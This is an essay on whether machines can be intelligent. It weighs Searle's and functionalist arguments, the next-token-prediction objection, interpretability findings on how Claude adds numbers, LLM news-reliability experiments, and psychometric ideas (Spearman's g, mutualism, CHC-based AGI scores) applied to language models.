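The philosopher John Searle thought that even a perfect simulation of a brain would lack understanding. In a 1980 paper, he imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, so the water flows in the same pattern as the signals in that brain, and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal powers, in particular its power to produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

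Functionalists, who hold that mental states are defined by the role they play, reply that whether a simulation produces the real thing depends on what it simulates. Simulated rain makes nothing wet because it contains no water, but a phone that simulates a pocket calculator does real sums. As far as ability goes, thinking seems more like adding than raining, since an emulated mathematician who proved a theorem would really have proved it. Searle could grant this and still deny that she understood the proof.

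He allowed that materials other than neurons might have the same causal powers and so be able to think, and said that this was a question for experiment. But he couldn't say what those powers were, so he couldn't say which experiment would detect them. A functionalist who can't say which patterns of activity matter has much the same problem. Settling this part of the dispute would require an explanation of how brains produce understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom sensibly treat reproducing human behaviour and learning as a separate goal from reproducing a conscious mind, and say that only the second assumes that the same mental state can occur in different materials.

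### Making something and explaining it

If engineers built a system that behaved like a person, they might think they had found out how people think. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) calls this belief "makeism" and argues against it, using sorting as an example. A computer can put a list of names in order by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are the wrong way round, or by taking each name in turn and inserting it in its place among those already sorted. Both methods produce the same list, so nobody can tell from the result which one the computer used. Minnick and colleagues mention a case in which other researchers connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, through software trained to imitate real flies, and the body still walked like a fly.

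Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that nobody could build a human-like system by machine learning in practice. They imagine an engineer with perfect data on what people do in different situations and any learning method she likes. She only has to produce, with a reasonable chance of success, a program that picks human-like behaviour somewhat more often than guessing would. They prove that a practical method for this would also solve a problem already known to be intractable, meaning that the work needed grows unmanageably as the problem gets larger. That problem is to decide, from sample inputs with yes-or-no answers, whether a small program could get them all right or whether no small program could do noticeably better than chance. They conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be "decoys" that distort our view of human thinking.

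*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a serious gap in this proof. The proof assumes that the engineer's method must work on data from any source, but she needs it to work only on human behaviour, which is highly structured. The same reasoning would prove that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, but computers learnt to do that years ago. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like", which nobody has. In any case, the theorem is about learning from behaviour, so it doesn't apply to a copy made by scanning a brain.

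The point about sorting still holds despite this criticism, but it is strongest when behaviour is the only evidence. With a copied brain, researchers can also examine and alter the parts. When Shiu and colleagues investigated why the second group of antennal neurons failed to activate the grooming neuron, they found three inhibitory neurons in between. Switching these off in the model let the signal through. Researchers can now test this possible explanation in flies, and they could hardly have found it by watching a fly clean its antennae. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that simulations can show how something might work, so they need not object to this.

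We do not always need to know how a machine works to recognise its intelligence. Anyone can check that a list of names is in alphabetical order without knowing how the computer sorted it, and a person who judges intelligence by ability can judge a machine the same way. The mathematician who calls Claude merely clever wants to know about the method. A faithful emulation of a human brain should satisfy him more easily than Claude does, because it would use the human method, even if nobody could explain that method.

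## Language models and the objection that they only predict the next word

Claude's developers made it by training a network to continue text, not by copying a brain. Many people think this training alone shows that Claude isn't intelligent.

Training starts with software that splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the network calculates

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

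which is the probability of each possible token, given what has come so far. After "To be or not to", for example, a well-trained network gives "be" a high probability. The software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of words of this, the network can write. It produces one token, adds it to the text and calculates the next.

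People learn to talk differently from language models. A child hears the word "hot" near a stove, and she usually wants something when she speaks. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, list seven differences between human and machine judgement, including experience, motivation and causal reasoning. They describe a language model as walking from one piece of language to the next across an enormous graph, without forming beliefs about the world. On this view, a person and a model who give the same answer reach it by different processes, and only the person makes a judgement. One of the researchers who hold this view wrote in Scientific American, "Where a human judges, a model correlates." Unlike Block's argument about the lookup table, this objection doesn't depend on the answers being stored in advance.

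In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we have no need to suppose that language models are intelligent, because a known mechanism already explains what they do. Engineers designed these models and know that they work by predicting tokens, whereas nobody can yet fully explain how human minds produce their behaviour. We also formed the concept of intelligence from human beings. Vannacci allows that a machine could be intelligent, but to show this, somebody would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism can't explain.

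Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, raise the objection against the *Nature* comment on human-level machine intelligence, which they also accuse of redefining AGI. They point out that psychologists have long known that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learnt to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that this doesn't show abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the task. They are right, but the pigeons could still recognise people in photographs, and few people would object to crediting them with a little intelligence for that.

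### Judging the news

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' main evidence that people and models judge differently is an experiment on news websites. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six language models the homepages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, an organisation that assesses news sites against explicit standards of accuracy and transparency.

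The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rejected about a third of them. The models were also more likely to reject a reliable site if it was right-leaning. Loru and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where extremist language and misinformation often occur together, rather than to political views in the models.

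In another test, the models saw only a site's web address. Loru and colleagues scored the results with a standard measure called F1, which combines precision (how many of the sites a model puts in a category belong there) with recall (how many of the sites that belong there it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Google's Gemini scored 0.86 when given an outlet's homepage and 0.78 without it. The GPT model scored 0.79 and 0.77. So the models drew heavily on what they had already learnt about the outlets. Similarly, someone who has read a newspaper for twenty years can say whether it is reliable without seeing today's front page.

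Finally, Loru and colleagues compared a language model with people. Fifty Italian-speaking adults with no training in checking sources each assessed six Italian news sites. They chose five criteria from a list of six and ranked them. Then they browsed each site, read up to two articles, scored the site on their chosen criteria and answered yes or no to "Is this website reliable?" The researchers built software agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash to follow the same steps. One agent ranked the criteria, two fetched the pages, five scored one criterion each, and another gave the verdict. The table compares the results for the 27 sites that both groups assessed.

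| | People | Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy as a criterion | Usually first | Usually first |
| Openness about who owns the site | Seldom chosen, often last | Among the top three |
| Emotive language and quality of writing | More important | Less important |
| Agreement with NewsGuard | No meaningful agreement | Caught every unreliable site, but rejected many reliable ones |

The agents also rejected 77 per cent of the sites that the people considered reliable.

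Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the experiment showed that models often reached the same verdicts as people, but in a different way. In their account, people who faced mixed evidence became less confident or withheld judgement, while the models gave confident answers. The main text of Loru and colleagues' article doesn't support this account, because participants had to answer yes or no and the text reports no measure of their confidence. The models' verdicts did resemble those of NewsGuard's professionals, but the ordinary participants disagreed with both.

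The criteria did differ, but the difference poses a problem for the objection. Loru and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers also consider who owns a site, and that untrained people often rely on superficial cues such as tone and fluent writing. If good judgement means looking past how plausible something sounds, the agents' criteria were arguably better than the participants'.

The experiment also has a more basic limitation. Loru and colleagues studied how the models reached their verdicts by collecting rankings of criteria and keywords that the models gave as reasons, but these are just more output. They show that the models and the participants set different priorities, as two human editors might. They can't show that the models were only associating words while the people were reasoning. Testing that would require looking inside the models.

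### From "it predicts" to "it just predicts"

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that much of the scepticism rests on a simple fallacy. Sceptics show that a language model is something unimpressive-sounding, such as "autocomplete on steroids", and conclude that it is *just* that. This doesn't follow, since Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player, and a van Gogh painting is both pigment suspended in oil and a work of art.

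A careful sceptic can add the premise that prediction fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply with a dilemma. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed what he was supposed to prove. But Vannacci could avoid the dilemma by describing the behaviour neutrally, as producing the word "Paris" after a question about the capital of France, and claiming that prediction explains it without any understanding.

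Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give him a better answer in *Deflating Deflationism*. They argue that an explanation of the mechanism makes a mental explanation superfluous only if the two compete, so that we can't accept both, and the explanation of the mechanism is the better one.

The first condition often fails. A neuroscientist might explain every movement of a chess player's hand by the activity of her neurons, and it would still be true that she moved her bishop because she saw a threat. If a complete account of the mechanism ruled out intelligence, a complete neuroscience would show that humans are not intelligent. Vannacci could reply that we already know humans are intelligent and only have to ask about machines. But he would then still call people intelligent after someone had explained how their brains work, so a known mechanism would not be what rules out intelligence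 in machines.

The second condition is harder to assess. An explanation that mentions only prediction is simpler, because it doesn't bring in beliefs or abilities. Grzankowski and colleagues object that it is also nearly uninformative, because it fits whatever the model writes, right or wrong. If I say that a model has learnt to add, you can expect it to get new sums right, and you can show that I was wrong if it doesn't. You would have no basis for that expectation if I said only that it predicts tokens. The correct token after "2 + 2 =" is the answer to a sum, and a model that predicts it may or may not do so by adding.

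Grzankowski and colleagues think the sceptic's explanation may succeed for reports of feelings. The training data contain many descriptions of feelings, so a model would learn to write "I feel sad" whether or not it felt anything. This explanation seems to compete with the claim that the model is reporting an experience. Arithmetic is different because a model can't reliably predict the answers to new sums without some way of getting them right, whereas it can predict what people write about sadness without being sad. So facts about training can weaken the evidence for some claims about a machine's mind but not for others.

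Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) answer this objection with a comparison to evolution in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. Natural selection favours creatures that leave more descendants, so by the sceptic's reasoning people are "just next-child producers". Yet this selection produced animals that can do geometry. They concede that our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than a collection of text, and that this may have mattered. The comparison shows that a simple goal needn't produce a simple system, but it can't show that training on text produces intelligence.

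In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that "only trained to predict the next token" is now usually false. Developers go on to train models with human feedback and with automatic rewards for correct answers, although prediction still takes up most of the data and computing power. Millière and Buckner call the sceptic's inference the "redescription fallacy". The sceptic overlooks the later training and treats the goal that shaped a network as a full description of what the network does. They think researchers usually have to study the trained network to find out what it can do.

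### Frogs and refrigerators

These replies rebut a bad argument against machine intelligence, but they give no reason to believe that machines are intelligent. Cappelen and Dever offer one, starting from the ordinary observation that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows something about it, and that anything that knows things also has beliefs. They add that answering is an action, and that anything that acts has intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, though they leave aside whether it is conscious.

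Cappelen and Dever reject the definition-first principle, which they call "The Reverse". A biologist who wants to study frogs goes out and finds some before she has a theory of what makes something a frog. We find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by asking some Mandarin speakers to talk to her, though linguists still disagree about what the rules of any language are. Anybody can see that a humanoid robot is walking without first defining "walk".

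For readers who doubt that anyone can simply observe understanding in a machine, they add a more formal argument:

1. People are excellent at detecting minds, so their judgements are strong evidence.
2. People who use this ability on language models judge that the models say and believe things.
3. So there is strong evidence that the models do, and we should accept it unless we find evidence against it.

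They don't treat the mere possibility of a mindless talker like Block's machine as a reason to think language models are mindless. Similarly, a man standing over a corpse with a knife might be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to think he is.

The first premise is the weakest. Cappelen and Dever would put our accuracy in detecting minds well above 99 per cent, because we hardly ever deny that the people around us have minds or suspect that our refrigerators do. But until recently, everything that could hold a conversation was a person, so an ability to detect people would have had the same record as an ability to detect minds. It would be no use with a machine that talks like a person. Cappelen and Dever raise this worry in a footnote and reply that we readily attribute minds to very strange creatures in stories. That shows how willing we are to attribute minds, but it can't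 show that we do so reliably, because in a story the author decides who has a mind.

Regnault's mercury thermometers agreed with each other at 100 degrees but not at 350. Our sense of who has a mind may likewise be reliable only in the range where people have tested it. Language models are outside that range, and they learnt from human writing to produce the signs of a mind that we respond to.

ELIZA is another difficulty. Cappelen and Dever say that nobody stays fooled by it for long, and that we all now recognise it has no mind. They may be right, although it still fooled some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators. But Cappelen and Dever explain ELIZA's lack of beliefs by saying that a few simple rules produced its canned replies, which is a fact about how it works. If such facts can count against ELIZA, they can in principle count against ChatGPT too.

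The comparison with frogs works only where people agree about the cases, and they don't agree about language models. Nora's case is more useful because we want to know what she can do. We can observe that a model understands a question in that sense by asking it follow-up questions, as a teacher would. It is harder to tell from a conversation whether the model does so by anything like thinking.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

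In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, as it answered short questions. They looked for features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, and traced how some features activate others. They tested such findings by strengthening or suppressing features and checking whether the model's output changed as expected.

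One of the questions was 36 + 59. A child at school adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The model instead used two routes at once. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other found only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. It then combined the two results and answered 95.

This works because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart: 85, 95, 105 and so on. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the one nearest the estimate must be right. Here the estimate was off by 3. The estimate replaces the carried 1, without which the answer would be 85.

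When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the 1. It had presumably learnt to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learnt to add in some other way. A model's description of its method may therefore be text it has learnt to produce, rather than an account of what it did. This is a further reason for caution about the news experiment, which relied on the reasons and criteria that models gave.

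The model can add, though in an unusual way, because it gets sums right, including sums it meets in unfamiliar places. Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 and 9 active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, for example where the model had to supply the publication year of a numbered volume of a journal. A sceptic might say that the model can't really add, because it combines a guess with a memorised table. But a table of final digits needs only 100 entries, whereas storing every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would take 10,000. Schoolchildren memorise much the same table of final digits.

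The difference still matters because the school method, unlike the model's two routes, works for numbers of any length. To add twelve-digit numbers by those routes, the model would need an estimate within 5 of a total in the hundreds of billions, which would be close to calculating the exact answer. So anyone who knew only how the model added two-digit numbers would have good reason to test it on long ones before relying on it. Its success with 36 and 59 wouldn't guarantee that it would pass, though it might, since models can also write out the school method line by line.

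### What researchers can find inside

Millière and Buckner set two conditions for saying that a pattern of activity inside a network represents something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, and the network must use that information. Their example is the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are" although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to tell from the network's activity whether the subject is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. So researchers also erase the information and check whether the network's performance changes. In one such experiment, the model became worse at subject-verb agreement.

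Cappelen and Dever are unenthusiastic about evidence of this kind, even though it might help them. Suppose that researchers find a part of an image-recognition network that responds most strongly to a certain arrangement of pixels. They see a dog's snout in the arrangement and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that it was the researchers who called it a snout. They also think that a model might reason even if researchers found no steps of reasoning inside it, just as people can follow grammatical rules without having those rules written anywhere in their heads.

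The experiment with verbs partly answers the first objection. If erasing what researchers label "plural" disrupts exactly the choices that depend on number, the label isn't just their interpretation. But Millière and Buckner accept that such tests aren't enough. A real representation can be mistaken, and to say when a pattern of activity is mistaken, we need an account of what it is supposed to represent. They favour accounts based on function, in which training plays the role that natural selection plays in animals. So researchers can measure what happens inside a network without a theory of intelligence, but they need at least part of a theory of representation to interpret the results.

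People who judge a model by its internal mechanisms also have to find those mechanisms first. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions they tried. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team still described a complete account of a model's mechanisms as difficult to achieve.

Vannacci acknowledges that a network's complexity makes its steps hard to retrace, but he still regards the mechanism as known. Engineers know how they trained the network and how each calculation in it works, but they couldn't have deduced from this that the model would add by estimating the total and looking up the last digit. The addition example also gives little support to those who believe that Claude thinks, because nobody has traced the process behind anything as long as its proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

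### When a difference in construction counts

Knowing how engineers built a system is often most useful for interpreting its mistakes. Earlier language models often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters. The failure is more like poor eyesight, but someone who didn't know about tokens might have concluded that the models couldn't count to three.

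Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured boy, "He is my son." Models answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, and some kept giving this answer when a changed version said that the mother had died. They had apparently recognised the riddle and overlooked the change. Many people similarly answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Nobody treats this lapse in reasoning as evidence that people can't reason.

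Quattrociocchi and colleagues have better evidence than the news experiment, though they mention it only briefly. In medical tests, some models kept giving correct answers when researchers withheld information that the questions depended on. The process matters here because these models were right for the wrong reason and will probably go wrong when the usual clues mislead. Researchers can detect this by removing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes, without defining intelligence or comparing the model with a brain.

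A difference in construction therefore counts against a machine when somebody can connect it to something the machine fails to do, or show that it makes the machine's success poor evidence for the ability in question. Pointing out that a model was trained to predict text does neither by itself. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount the mathematical results that models had produced by early 2026, arguing that these mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had worked on them. Lack of attention can't explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open. To show that Claude's proof mostly recombined known techniques, someone would need evidence from the proof itself, which people can barely read, or from what went on inside the model, which they can't yet fully explain.

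## Scoring machines with a theory of human intelligence

Psychologists can't usually see how people arrive at their answers either, and they have never agreed on a definition of intelligence, but they have measured it for more than a century. If their tests are sound, perhaps machines could take them too.

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Edwin Boring explained how psychologists could measure something they hadn't defined. If a large group of people take an intelligence test, their scores differ widely. If they take it again, the scores hardly change, however hard they try to do better. If they take a different test, the differences between them are roughly the same. Boring proposed to use the word "intelligence" for whatever lies behind this pattern, and so to say that "Intelligence is what the tests test."

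He called the definition narrow, regretted that psychologists hadn't chosen a more technical term, and expected to extend the definition as they observed more. He also thought the tests left out much of the mind. Some competent army surgeons had scored poorly, and he saw no reason to doubt either their competence or their scores. He suggested that intelligence was like an engine's power, and that a surgeon with less of it had taken longer to become competent, as a weaker car takes longer to climb a hill in low gear.

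The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, had warned that people would take such a test for a measure like a foot rule or a pair of scales, because its results are numbers. People have learnt to isolate length and weight wherever they occur, in soldiers, bricks or molecules of chlorine, but nobody had isolated intelligence in this way. Psychologists also tested animals with mazes and puzzle boxes, but Boring held that a maze couldn't count as an intelligence test, in his sense, until somebody had shown that success in it correlated with intelligence. A machine that takes a test designed for people raises the same difficulty as an animal in a maze.

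### Latin, arithmetic and musical pitch

Boring relied on a discovery that the British psychologist Charles Spearman had published in *General Intelligence* in 1904. Spearman compared how well boys at a preparatory school did in their school subjects, in music and at telling apart two nearly identical tones. He calculated the correlation between each pair of measures, which is 0 if boys who do well on one show no tendency to do well on the other, and 1 if the two rise exactly in step. The table gives five of his six measures.

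| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.78 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation is positive, and later psychologists have found the same with many other tests and groups of people. Spearman concluded that all these activities draw to different degrees on "some common fundamental Function", which psychologists now call g, for general intelligence.

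A single factor can account for the table surprisingly well. Suppose that each subject has a loading, which is its correlation with g, and that the subjects have nothing else in common. The correlation between any two of them is then the product of their loadings:

r(A, B) = loading of A × loading of B

Loadings of 0.96 for classics, 0.83 for English, 0.73 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.65 for music reproduce all ten correlations to within 0.04. For English and music, for example, the product of their loadings is 0.54, and Spearman observed a correlation of 0.51.

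The founder of this kind of measurement rejected the definition-first principle. He left open what g was, writing that scientists often "precisely measure things whose real nature is concealed from view", and gave electricity as an example.

But the table reflects only differences between the boys. Spearman calculated each correlation from how far each boy stood above or below the middle of the group, so if every boy had gained twenty marks in classics, no number in the table would have changed. If all the boys had been equally good at everything, there would have been no differences to correlate and no g, however brilliant they were. The boys could also all follow a conversation and remember what they had done the day before. These abilities are surely part of intelligence, but the correlations couldn't reveal them because the boys hardly differed in them. Psychologists who want to tell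 people apart have little reason to test for such abilities, but a machine may lack them.

### Is there a g for lakes?

The correlations also don't show that any single thing inside the boys produced them. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues asked readers to imagine measuring the water quality, plants and animals of several lakes, and finding that lakes which did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. A statistician could extract a g factor for lakes, but a biologist wouldn't look for a single underlying cause, equivalent to mental energy, to explain it. The measures rise together because the parts of a lake support each other, as when clean water helps plants and plants help fish.

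Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that mental abilities do the same as a child develops. A better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make her memory more efficient. They called this mutualism and borrowed an equation from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help it gets from another ability, j, and the sum covers all the other abilities.

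They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They drew every K independently, with an average of 3, so that a person with a high limit for memory was no likelier than anyone else to have a high limit for language. Every M was 0.05. An ability stops growing when it equals its own K plus 0.05 times the total of the other fifteen abilities. Solving the sixteen equations together gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × S) / 1.05

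where S is the sum of all sixteen Ks. For an average person S is 48, so each ability reaches 12 instead of 3. The same S enters all of a person's scores, so the scores correlate. By this formula the correlation between any two is 1.04/2.04, or 0.51, and the simulated correlations were indeed close to 0.5.

In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues removed the mutual help and gave the Ks a correlation of 0.5, as if a common cause influenced all of them. The scores again correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted both sets of data well. The two models are statistically equivalent in this case, so nobody could tell from the correlations which one produced them. When the amounts of help are uneven, mutualism produces uneven correlations, like those in Spearman's table.

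S is a total, so people can have a high S for different reasons. One person may have an exceptional memory, another a gift for language and a third no weak abilities. There is no one thing to find in all three of their brains, so S is not just another name for g, though a defender of g might say it is. Mutualism also helps to explain why test scores in the first three years of life barely predict scores at eighteen, since an ability's starting level in the model has no effect on its final level. This supports mutualism but does not prove it. An older rival theory explains the correlations by supposing that different tests draw on overlapping samples of small mental processes. Critics object that this theory predicts general impairments after brain damage, when the effects are sometimes very specific.

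*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* illustrates the choice with temperature, which causes thermometer readings, and an economic index, which only summarises how companies are doing. If g is like the index, Boring's slogan is truer than he intended. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that under mutualism g has no causal role and that searching for it in the genes or the brain is useless.

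### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

Psychologists have since combined a century of such studies into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, or CHC, named after three of them. It has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and more than eighty narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists grouped these abilities mainly by which test scores rise and fall together from person to person.

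Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used this model to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its mental abilities. They turned CHC's broad abilities into ten areas worth ten points each, so a system with 100 points is an AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their list with a standard one of sixteen broad abilities and finds that they dropped six physical or sensory ones. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

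They scored two OpenAI models. Many of the tasks resemble those psychologists give to people, such as working out an unstated rule for sorting cards, mentally rotating a shape or recalling the plot of a film seen last weekend.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
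| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so these totals are little guide to current AI, but they show how the method works. Using it revealed a gap that most benchmarks would have missed. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which every healthy adult does without trying.

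*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with taking their areas from an existing theory. Nobody can make a system look better by dropping the areas it does badly in, unless they openly revise the definition. But the theory supplies only the list of areas, so Hendrycks and colleagues had to adapt the tests and choose the weights themselves. Their score also measures breadth across areas without requiring a system to cope with new conditions, and the engineer with a bridge to check most wants to know whether it can.

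They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Suppose that an office manager gives 20 per cent each to knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and divides the remaining 20 per cent equally among the other six areas. With each area marked out of 100, GPT-5's total is

0.20 × (90 + 100 + 100 + 70) + 0.033 × (40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) = 72 + 7 = 79

A robot designer might instead give vision and each of the three kinds of memory a weight of 20 per cent. GPT-5's total then falls to 39, the same as GPT-4's total with the office manager's weights.

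However, GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every area, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. We can know that one model is better than another without knowing how to weigh memory against mathematics. But how close either model is to a human being depends on the weights.

Other researchers have chosen very different weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement. A system with no body that was perfect at everything else would get 50 per cent.

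*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because strength in one area can then hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would avoid this, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score zero, because neither could store memories, and the measure would not show the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a total can mislead. They say a system with 90 points and no ability to store memories would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. This is good advice, because CHC is a theory of how people differ and contains no rule for combining a machine's scores.

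Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", can hide a model's weakness. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may reread a very long record of earlier conversations each time it answers. Someone who judges intelligence by what a system can do might reply that people also rely on written records, such as diaries. Hendrycks and colleagues' best answer is that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. A tester can check for that failure by returning to the system after a month, without deciding whether rereading a record counts as memory.

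### Treating language models as the class

CHC groups abilities by how they vary together among people, and they might vary differently among machines. Researchers can test this by repeating Spearman's study with language models in place of the boys and benchmarks in place of the school subjects.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) applied a theory of human intelligence to the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. A single general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in studies of people. They didn't call it artificial general intelligence, partly because their benchmarks were more alike than the tests in a full human battery, which would have made the factor look stronger. They preferred the term "achievement" because the scores seemed to reflect what the models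 had learnt and gave little evidence of reasoning about new problems. Newer models reason much better, but it is still unclear what the factor represents.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found an even stronger factor. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, advanced science and coding. One factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation.

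Much of this has a mundane explanation. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will correlate, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren aged five to eighteen. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the factor still accounted for 77 per cent. But the models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers all try to do well on the same well-known benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research closely linking models' scores to the amount of computing used in training. So machines' scores may have something closer to a common cause than people's do, but that cause could be the size of a company's budget.

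Krakauer also reports that the factor has weakened. It accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, and for 64 per cent among four models released after September 2024. He takes this as a sign that models have begun to specialise, though four models are far too few to establish that, as he admits. When he added the models one at a time instead of splitting them by date, the factor's share on the same benchmarks stayed above 90 per cent.

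He also converts the factor into a score from 0 to 100 for each model. Llama 2 gets 0, GPT-4 gets 58, and o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both get 100. These scores are only relative to the nineteen models in the sample, so adding a much better model would lower the top two scores even though those models hadn't changed.

After he removed the effect of release date, benchmark scores in school mathematics correlated 0.90 with scores in writing code, which was higher than their correlation with competition mathematics. Competition mathematics correlated 0.86 with advanced science. Hendrycks and colleagues put both kinds of mathematics in one area. Nineteen models are too few to show that this grouping is wrong for machines, but the correlations give a reason to check before assuming that CHC's groups apply.

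### The same test, a different ability

Some human tests measure something different in a machine. A psychologist may read out a list of digits and ask for them in reverse. People can hold only a few digits in mind, and those who can hold more also tend to reason better, so the task gives some evidence of how well they reason. But a language model has the whole list in its input. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and zero for reasoning about new problems, which would be a very surprising combination in a person. Chen points out that even the word "memory" means something different for a computer, since we can add more of it.

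People who write tests for humans also leave out whatever humans find easy. They rarely ask the same question in several wordings, because few candidates would understand one version and not another, but language models sometimes answer differently when a question is reworded. Similarly, American competition papers that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's success on them doesn't show that it can handle larger numbers.

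Psychologists use "construct validity" to mean the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. A construct is an attribute, such as intelligence, that we infer from test results because we can't observe it directly. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) traces the term to a 1955 article by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Cronbach and Meehl thought a test needs this kind of validation whenever it is supposed to measure an attribute that is "not 'operationally defined'", so the requirement doesn't apply to intelligence as Boring first defined it.

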